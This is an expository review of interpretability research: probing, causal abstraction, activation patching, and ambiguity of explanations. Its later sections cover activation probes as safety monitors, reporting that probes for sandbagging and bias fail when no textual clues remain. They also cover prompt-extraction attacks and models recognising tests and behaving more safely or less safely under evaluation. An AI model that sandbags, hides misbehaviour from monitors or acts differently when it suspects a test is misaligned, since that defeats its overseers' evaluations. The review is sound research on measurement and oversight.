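A researcher who had probed for only one of the three methods could have concluded that the models used it. All three intermediates are decodable because they depend on ω and Δt. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. Probes for the other two intermediates scored about as well on these as on the real activations, so the researchers regard those two intermediates as by-products.

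The interventions give clearer evidence for the matrix exponential. Replacing an activation with one built from exp(AΔt) caused errors about ten times smaller than the alternatives did. Kantamneni and colleagues also built activations with a false value of Δt. The models' predictions changed to match it, most reliably when the activations came from the matrix exponential.

This is good evidence that many of the models use the coefficients in the exact rule, but it doesn't show how the models obtain them. The coefficients stay the same throughout a series, so a model could estimate them from earlier pairs of states by ordinary regression, without working out ω or computing an exponential. A Taylor series with enough terms would produce the same matrix. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use other methods alongside the one they identified.

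The results were much weaker when they added friction, which makes the oscillation die away. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell from 0.84 to 0.54, barely above the 0.51 for the multistep method, and the share of variance it explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. They report no successful intervention for this case and advise caution about how far the finding generalises.

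## Boolean functions: several explanations that pass the same causal tests

In the earlier tasks, researchers used interventions when probes and behavioural experiments didn't settle a question. But each intervention tested only a few hypotheses, so we don't know how many others would have passed the same tests.

Testing whether several explanations pass the same causal tests requires a network small enough for a computer to try nearly all of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained such networks on Boolean functions, which take 0s and 1s and return a 0 or a 1. Their main example is XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

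### Circuits and interchanges

A full explanation of such a network identifies both the procedure and the neurons that carry it out. Some researchers look first for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then interpret its neurons. To score a circuit, they delete everything else and run what remains:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree)

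Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They test the match with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results the algorithm predicts. They pick two inputs, a base and a source, and run the algorithm on the base with one intermediate value replaced by its value on the source. They then make the same swap in the network, using the neurons that supposedly hold that value, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

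interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs on which the outputs agree) / (all pairs of base and source)

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs for each intermediate.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to work through an interchange by hand (this one is not from the study). Let

p = ReLU(a + b)

q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = p − 2q

and count any output above ½ as 1.

| Input | p | q | Output | a or b | a and b |
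|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The candidate algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. To test whether p holds "or" and q holds "and", we can use 00 as the base and 11 as the source, and replace the base values of "or" and p with their source values. The algorithm then has "or" = 1 and "and" = 0, so it outputs 1. The network has p = 2 and q = 0, so it outputs 2, which also counts as 1. This agreement is informative because the correct answer for both inputs is 0, so copying either input's answer would not have produced a 1.

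The other 15 swaps of p and all 16 swaps of q also succeed, so both intermediates have perfect interchange accuracy. But p holds the number of 1s, and an algorithm that counts the 1s and subtracts 2 when both bits are 1 also passes all 32 swaps. The ambiguity is mild here because "or" is a coarser description of the count and it is easy to see that p takes three values.

### Counting the explanations

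Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in their XOR network. They then looked for logic gates that fit each neuron, where a gate fits if some threshold on the neuron's activation sorts the inputs as the gate would. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

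These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Adding a superfluous connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 presumably overlap. Some interpretations are also nearly identical. An appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, which has two neurons in each hidden layer. Two assign the same gates to all four hidden neurons. In one, the output is 1 whenever the first neuron of the second layer is 0. The other also requires that layer's second neuron to be 1. They disagree only when both neurons are 0, which doesn't happen on any input.

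Other interpretations on the list do conflict. In half of them, the first neuron of the first layer computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and its neighbour computes NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). In the other half, the gates are swapped. Both readings fit because each neuron is most active on 00, less active on 01 and 10, and least active on 11. A low threshold makes it a NAND gate and a high threshold makes it a NOR gate. Like p in the worked example, these neurons take more values than a binary variable can represent, so the explanation depends on the choice of threshold.

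In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits.

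Training a network on several Boolean functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network with more tasks has fewer neurons available for each. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. However, those layers were only three neurons wide, so the result is weak evidence about ambiguity in the wide layers of a large network.

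### Matching any network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so other researchers also allow maps that combine neurons. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's variables, or translate first and intervene on the algorithm, and get the same answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

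τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

To test for such a match, researchers apply a reversible map φ to the activations from the base and source runs. They replace the coordinates of φ(h_base) assigned to one variable with the same coordinates of φ(h_source), then apply φ⁻¹ and continue the base run from the resulting activation. This patches neurons if φ changes nothing, and directions if φ is a rotation. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation to make as many interchanges as possible succeed.

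Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible map. They proved that a network then matches any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
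- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

As in ordinary practice, the interventions may use only values that arise from actual inputs, including inputs with earlier swaps applied. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost always holds for untrained transformers if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold for real language models.

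The proof relies on how freely φ can be chosen. Since no two inputs share an activation, φ can in effect identify the input and look up the value of any variable. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can select an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map does the computing, much as a powerful enough probe can count the 1s in a string by itself.

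Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps for Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom found a key, and Tom gave it to" with the other person's name. The candidate algorithm had a single intermediate variable that recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA.

When the map was an eight-layer reversible neural network, interchange accuracy for the largest model was nearly perfect at every stage of training, but the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Untrained models of every size reached perfect interchange accuracy, even though they could not do the task and so didn't meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

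In a smaller experiment, a network saw four objects and had to decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the two comparisons dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network stores their results in earlier layers. The drop disappeared with flexible maps, and even an untrained network scored above 80%.

The flexible maps failed for one algorithm, whose intermediate value was a copy of the first object. Interchange accuracy stayed around 50%. By the theorem, a perfect map exists, but training may not find it, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small.

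### Why so much depends on linearity

If the maps must be linear, a model can once again fail the test. On the names task, the linear maps' interchange accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This is good evidence that training produced the algorithm only if a model using the algorithm would store its variables linearly, which the experiment does not test.

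If a linear map fails, the model may be using another algorithm, or it may store the right variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Linear probes missed the disc colours in Othello-GPT for the second reason. Allowing non-linear maps would avoid such misses, but then even an untrained model can pass the test. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

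Linear maps have the same advantage as linear probes, since later layers can use a linearly stored variable immediately. But an MLP can also extract variables stored in other ways, and a model need not store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linearity because the linear results closely followed the model's performance, though they admit they cannot justify this formally. The linear maps also sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

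### Restricting the map, or asking less of the explanation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued in the 1980s and 1990s that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the mapping between them is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues discuss the new theorem as a stronger version of this argument. They are willing to accept its conclusion about implementation, because even a contrived map gives a researcher control over the network, at least in principle, but they deny that every such map gives a good explanation.

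One of their examples uses two Boolean circuits that compare four bits. The first computes B₁, which is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and B₂, which is 1 if the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if B₁ = B₂. The second computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which is the final answer, computed directly from all four bits. The second circuit has no variable for B₂, but one can recover it because D₁ = D₂ exactly when the last two bits are equal. A suitable translation therefore turns the second circuit into the first. But to set B₁ in the second circuit, an experimenter has to change D₁ and also rewrite the rule that computes D₂, so it seems a stretch to say that this circuit compares the pairs separately.

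One reply is to allow only certain maps, such as linear ones, but that restriction again needs justifying. Geiger and colleagues emphasise generalisation more. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one matching. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for a pair of arrows. A map that depends on peculiarities of the familiar inputs gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

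Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. Held-out sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem, so the choice of held-out inputs matters here as much as in a behavioural experiment. This reply seems the most practical, because a researcher can run the test without first settling how the model stores its variables. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the contrived maps are hard to find, but that is less reassuring, since Sutter and colleagues found nearly perfect ones for most of the algorithms they tried.

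Méloux and colleagues consider the more relaxed position that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring evidence that the parts left out of a circuit have no effect.

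*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the relaxed position into a procedure. Researchers state a set of questions about particular inputs and interventions, fit a simplified model of the network to answer them, and judge that explanation by its errors. The paper also separates two causes of ambiguity. In underspecification, the evidence fits too many explanations, so the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination occurs when several pathways in the network are each enough to produce the behaviour, and it calls for more targeted interventions. This kind of redundancy also complicated the bracket experiments, where researchers could still decode depth with refitted probes after an ablation.

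Stating the questions in advance helps to decide whether two explanations conflict. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR circuit's outputs can use either of its two nearly identical interpretations. The difference matters when editing the second layer, because copying the two neurons' activations from two different runs can set both to 0. The differences between Clock and Pizza also matter only for some purposes.

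### Control through an inactive pathway

Prediction and control can come apart from what the model normally does, even with a linear map that patches a single direction. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how. To patch along a direction v of length 1, one computes

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

Their toy example has three neurons. An input x produces the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

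0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source:

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The patch leaves the third neuron unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first neuron and uses it to switch on the second, which is inactive in every normal run. The output is still exactly what the source would have produced, which makes the direction appear to carry the signal.

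Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a version of the names task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The first three rows of the table show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

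| Patch | MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| Trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Trained direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Answers switched by the trained direction | 4.2 | 74.8 |

The disconnected part is the part of the direction that has no effect on the next step, like the first neuron in the toy example. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on it. Replacing the MLP's whole activation made the model slightly more confident of the correct name, which is hard to explain if the MLP normally carries the order of the names. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend checking more than the final output and patching in the residual stream, because no earlier signal can bypass it.

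Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded to an earlier version of the paper in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They object to calling these effects illusions and argue that removing the disconnected part can make a sound direction look bad. In the three-neuron network, patching the third neuron is the sound choice and changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of the third neuron's direction is also disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without this part, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

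By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps two-fifths of its effect, so the test favours the wrong direction here. Rescaling what remains to length 1, as the original code apparently did, doesn't help because both directions then have their full effect.

Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network. They also regard the GPT-2 evidence as weak, because they count a patch that switches at most 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. But the result for the whole MLP activation doesn't depend on the disputed test. Besides the patch with the low success rate, Makelov and colleagues also patched facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in the larger GPT-2 XL. There, patching single directions in an MLP did change the model's answers, while patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

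Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is about aims. A direction that steers the output is useful for control whether or not the model normally uses it, but it is poor evidence about how the model computes its answers without intervention.

### A placebo direction in a chess model

A direction can also affect the output for reasons that have little to do with its label. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied absolute pins in a transformer with 270 million weights that plays chess without searching ahead. A piece is absolutely pinned when it may not move because that would expose its own king to attack. A linear probe detected pins much better than baselines using the raw board, an untrained model or random labels. Patching along the difference between the average activations with and without a pin changed the model's predictions of how good a position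 or move was.

The experimenters then tried a placebo direction of the same size, which represented whether a king is aligned on the board with a piece that attacks along lines, such as a rook or bishop. This direction was almost perpendicular to the pin direction but changed the output more. Every pin requires such an alignment, so the model may respond to exposed lines in general, with pins as a special case. A comparison with random directions alone would not have raised this possibility.

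The effect of patching also depended on which output the experimenters measured. The model sorts its predicted values into buckets, and patching often moved a prediction into another bucket. But when they scored each available move separately, the move the model recommended rarely changed. In both this model and a version with 9 million weights, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where patching had the most effect. The bucket changes show that the patch affects the model's evaluations, but they are weak evidence that information about pins guides its choice of moves.

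## From toy tasks to language models

In a toy task, researchers can check a probe or a patch against a rule they wrote themselves. Nobody can list the intermediate values a language model should compute when it judges a sentence or recalls where a city is, so similar mistakes are harder to notice. Researchers have still found several, mostly by making the same kinds of comparison as in the toy tasks.

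### Grammar

If syntax probes reveal the structure a language model relies on, models with higher probe scores should also handle grammar better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights.

The behavioural test was BLiMP, a collection of 67 test suites that each contain 1,000 minimal pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

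The probes tried to recover each sentence's parse tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. The best known of them, the structural probe, learns a matrix B such that

d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j in the tree, and hᵢ and hⱼ are their activations. Connecting the words by the shortest predicted distances gives a tree, and the score is the share of links it gets right. The second probe restricted B to a rotation followed by rescaling, and the third predicted directly which word each word depends on. Agarwal and colleagues trained all three on a standard collection of parsed sentences and applied them to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP. They then used each probe's score to predict accuracy across the 32 models:

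| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Direct prediction of links | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant. With only 32 models, the estimates are imprecise, but the first row still gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.30. A probe score 10 points higher would therefore go with a change in accuracy of −0.3 to 3 points, which is a weak relationship at best.

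Anaphor agreement, which requires a word such as "herself" to match the noun it refers to, was the only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena on which accuracy correlated significantly with any of these probes' scores. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because of a control probe they had trained to predict how similar two words are in meaning, regardless of the sentence. The control's score correlated with accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation can appear even when a probe has nothing to do with grammar.

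They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult suites, where one link should matter most, such as the one between "dogs" and "bark". In three of the suites, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. Agreement would be about the same if the two were unrelated, because a model that gets half the pairs right will agree with any unrelated probe half the time, however accurate the probe is.

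Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests "remain the gold standard". This is reasonable for testing whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, since BLiMP measures that directly. But this does not mean BLiMP reveals how a model chooses. A model could prefer "bark" because it has identified the subject, or because plural nouns and plural verbs often appear near each other.

The result also doesn't show that the models ignore syntax. The probes test for the trees of one grammatical theory, and a model might represent sentence structure differently, just as Othello-GPT represented discs as "mine" and "yours". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. Schiffman did, but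 the direction that controlled verb agreement represented singular and plural, not a parse tree.

### What the wording gives away

In Othello, remembering who placed each disc predicted its colour better than a linear probe for black and white did. Garg made similar comparisons for published probes of language models. The baseline was the best prediction that a classifier or regression made from the spelling or wording of the input alone, using counts of short letter sequences and, for whole sentences, counts of words and word pairs.

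In the first case, a 2024 study, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places, and the dates of people, works and headlines, from the language model Llama 2. The table gives R² for a small and a large version of the model, then the share of the headroom (the gap between floor and ceiling) that the large model's probe recovered.

| Target | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
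|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The spelling of a place name predicts its location surprisingly well, presumably because place names reflect the languages of their regions. Still, the probes for places worldwide and in the US score far above the floor, so Llama 2 adds information that is not in the names. Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which makes the values in the last column too low. The floor could also be too low, because a better method might extract more information from the text, and this would make the values too high.

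The New York result looks different. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model did best there and suggested that larger models might form a map of the city. But that model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's 95% interval, 0.29 to 0.37. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may make better use of these clues. Gurnee and Tegmark's own check supports this explanation, since their probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training. These scores are therefore not evidence that Llama 2 has a map of New York, though it may still have one.

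Garg's second case was a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, who reported a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. A classifier given only the wording of the statements predicted truth barely better than chance on most of their datasets, except for comparisons of numbers, where it scored 0.97 to 0.99. If the numbers stop at ninety-nine, a claim that some number is larger than ninety-five is nearly always false, so a classifier can learn the answer from the words after "than".

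Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another is a better test because the same verbal clues rarely help in both. The table compares the floor with the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's probes on two sizes of Llama 2:

| Training statements | Test statements | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
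| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes detect something more general than wording. The last row shows how easily a probe can learn the wrong thing. A number that makes "larger than" false tends to make "smaller than" true, so a classifier that relies on wording gets every test statement wrong. The 13B probe made nearly the same mistakes, which suggests that it had learned something about the sizes of the numbers instead of truth. When the training data included both comparisons, size alone no longer predicted the answer, and the probe worked even on translations.

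The third case is whether a model represents its user. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's text classifier reached 92% to 98% without using the model. It could do this because language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and had filled them with clues. Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user.

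For three of the attributes, Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on conversations written by another, and its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. If probes scored well above that in the same test, that would be evidence for more than a summary of the user's words.

### Probes as monitors

Developers also want to use probes to catch unwanted behaviour, so it matters whether a probe detects anything that isn't already visible in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions to the model or its written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. AUROC measures how reliably a probe ranks examples of the behaviour above other examples, and chance is 50 points (0.5).

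The experimenters also trained models to show some of these behaviours without mentioning them. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. An AUROC of 0.51 is close to chance, so the probe is useless for finding silent sandbagging. The extra training may have changed the models in other ways, so the missing text may not account for the whole difference.

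*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall. Probes for malicious requests had an AUROC of 1.0, which dropped below 0.10 when the experimenters removed the most predictive words. This shows that the probes depended on those words, but a probe with no information would still score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probes almost always ranked harmless requests as more malicious than malicious ones, so the edited malicious and harmless requests must still have differed in some systematic way that reversed the probes' ranking.

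A probe that relies on the text can still be a useful detector. In *I've Decided to Leak* (2025), a linear probe predicted whether a model would reveal its hidden instructions before the model produced any tokens. AUROC was above 0.9 in every model tested, including on new instructions and new attacks. The probe may detect something like a decision to comply, or the kind of request that usually succeeds. An operator can use it to block leaks without knowing which it detects, as long as future attacks resemble those in the test.

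The difference matters when an attacker tries something new, or when a model misbehaves without leaving any sign in the text. Monitoring activations would be most valuable in the second case, because other monitors can already read the text.

### One concept, many directions

A probe's result can also depend on the prompts used to build it. Researchers have tried to measure whether language models notice that they are being tested by comparing two sets of activations, one from prompts that announce an evaluation and one from prompts that suggest ordinary use. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they then use to classify other prompts. A common score is

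max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) asked how much this score depends on the wording. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside each. To test whether larger models are better at noticing tests, Noël then correlated the score with model size for each pair, using four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had found opposite signs, and both results fall within this range.

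The directions also differed between wordings. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs averaged 0.37. The directions have something in common, but most of what each one captures is specific to the wordings it was built from.

Noël attributes only 0.8% of the variation in scores to differences between the four models. This figure would probably be higher for a more varied set of models, since these four hardly differed once Noël averaged over all the wordings. Comparisons based on one wording were also unreliable in two other model families. Their reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.26 across the three families, well below the usual standard of 0.8. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine or ten wordings, while most studies use one.

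The score also has a high baseline. It is the largest deviation from chance at any layer, whether above or below, so even a meaningless direction will score above zero. When Noël randomly swapped the labels used to build the direction, the resulting direction still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The scoring prompts made the task easier still, because those labelled as tests were multiple-choice questions and the rest were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993.

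Another study, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, partly separated a prompt's format from its purpose. The probes responded mainly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise across free-text prompts. Neither study shows that models can't recognise tests. Noël also reanalysed a published finding that scores rise with size across 15 models, and the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after the one correction the released data allowed.

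### When a model recognises a test

If language models do recognise tests, behavioural experiments on them have a problem that experiments on the toy tasks didn't. The parity model receives a string of 0s and 1s whether or not someone is testing it, so its behaviour in a test is a fair sample of its behaviour on such strings. A test prompt for a language model often contains hints that it is a test, such as an implausible scenario, and these may change the model's behaviour. This distribution shift between testing and ordinary use can occur without any intention to deceive.

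A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better or worse in the test than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this ability, points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Developers already report the problem in their own documents. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model often stated that it was being tested, and Anthropic explained that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly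 cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and says that readers should consider its findings on evaluation awareness alongside its test results.

A model that mentions a test might have behaved the same way if it had not recognised the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. The evidence on how closely these are linked is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned tests often behaved more safely,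 and other work in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what probes detect with what models write, using six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. At the best layer, a probe separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The probe's score also poorly predicted which prompts would produce such a sign. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six the highest correlation was lower than random directions achieved.

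Adding the probe's direction to the activations made models mention evaluation more. In the four models tested, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

The real conversations and the test questions came from different datasets, so the probes could have been responding to differences in format. The results therefore do not establish that the models recognise tests but rarely say so. The direction came from 16 pairs of short prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". Adding this direction may prompt a model to write about evaluators even if no similar signal arises during a test. Heidari and colleagues also rated only what the models said about being tested, so the experiment does not show whether recognising a test made the models' other behaviour safer.

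Interventions that measure behaviour are more informative. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic suppressed directions associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, and the model then cooperated more often with misuse. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was. But, as with the chess model, researchers would need to compare this effect with the effect of suppressing other meaningful directions, because suppressing any of them could weaken the model's caution for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness.

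Researchers can also recover some of the advantages of a toy task by training a language model to respond to tests in a known way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then changed its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference themselves, they could check whether the intervention worked. The intervention may work less well on a model that has learned to recognise tests by itself.

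The concept being measured is also less clear in practice. OpenAI describes a case where a model's written reasoning mentions both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is unclear whether the reasoning is about being tested or being trained. In another case, the reasoning is about maximising reward, and uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. A probe built to detect tests might miss such reasoning, or detect it for a different reason.

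### Arithmetic inside a language model

Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison with the toy tasks, because language models often have to do modular addition. For example, six months after August is February, since 8 + 6 is 14, which is 2 modulo 12. Small networks trained on modular addition place the numbers on circles, and earlier work found that language models also arrange the months in a circle. A language model might therefore find the answer by moving around the circle of months.

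Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours.

To find where the addition happens, they used distributed alignment search to locate the directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. When they swapped the starting month between two prompts at the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, the model gave the answer expected from the swap nearly every time. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer itself worked. The MLP evidently combines the two inputs. Probes could not reliably find a circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

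Patching between different tasks provides the best evidence that the intermediate result is an ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it answered such questions correctly without the patch. Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to produce 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but patching them produced different numbers, which would be impossible if the patch carried only a position on a circle of 12 months.

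These patches avoid some of the problems found in small Boolean networks. Feucht and colleagues fitted the directions separately for each task, so patching from one task to another tested the directions in a situation they had not been fitted to. But patches from months to addition gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in just over 60% of cases.

The patches also explained some of the model's mistakes. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When the experimenters patched from month questions that it had answered incorrectly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then made its error when converting the sum to a month, but a behavioural experiment would have recorded only the wrong month.

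Llama does use trigonometric features like those in the toy models. It represents a sum n through values close to

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 14 has the same position as 4 and 24, so this circle gives the last digit, and longer periods help to distinguish the rest. These periods suit decimal numbers, not a cycle of 12 months. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, carry out the addition in separate groups for different periods.

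Feucht and colleagues then trained probes for these features on ordinary addition and used the probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed as predicted, which is unusually good evidence that a model uses the information a probe detects. But they had to amplify the features to ten times their normal strength, and they acknowledge that the features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

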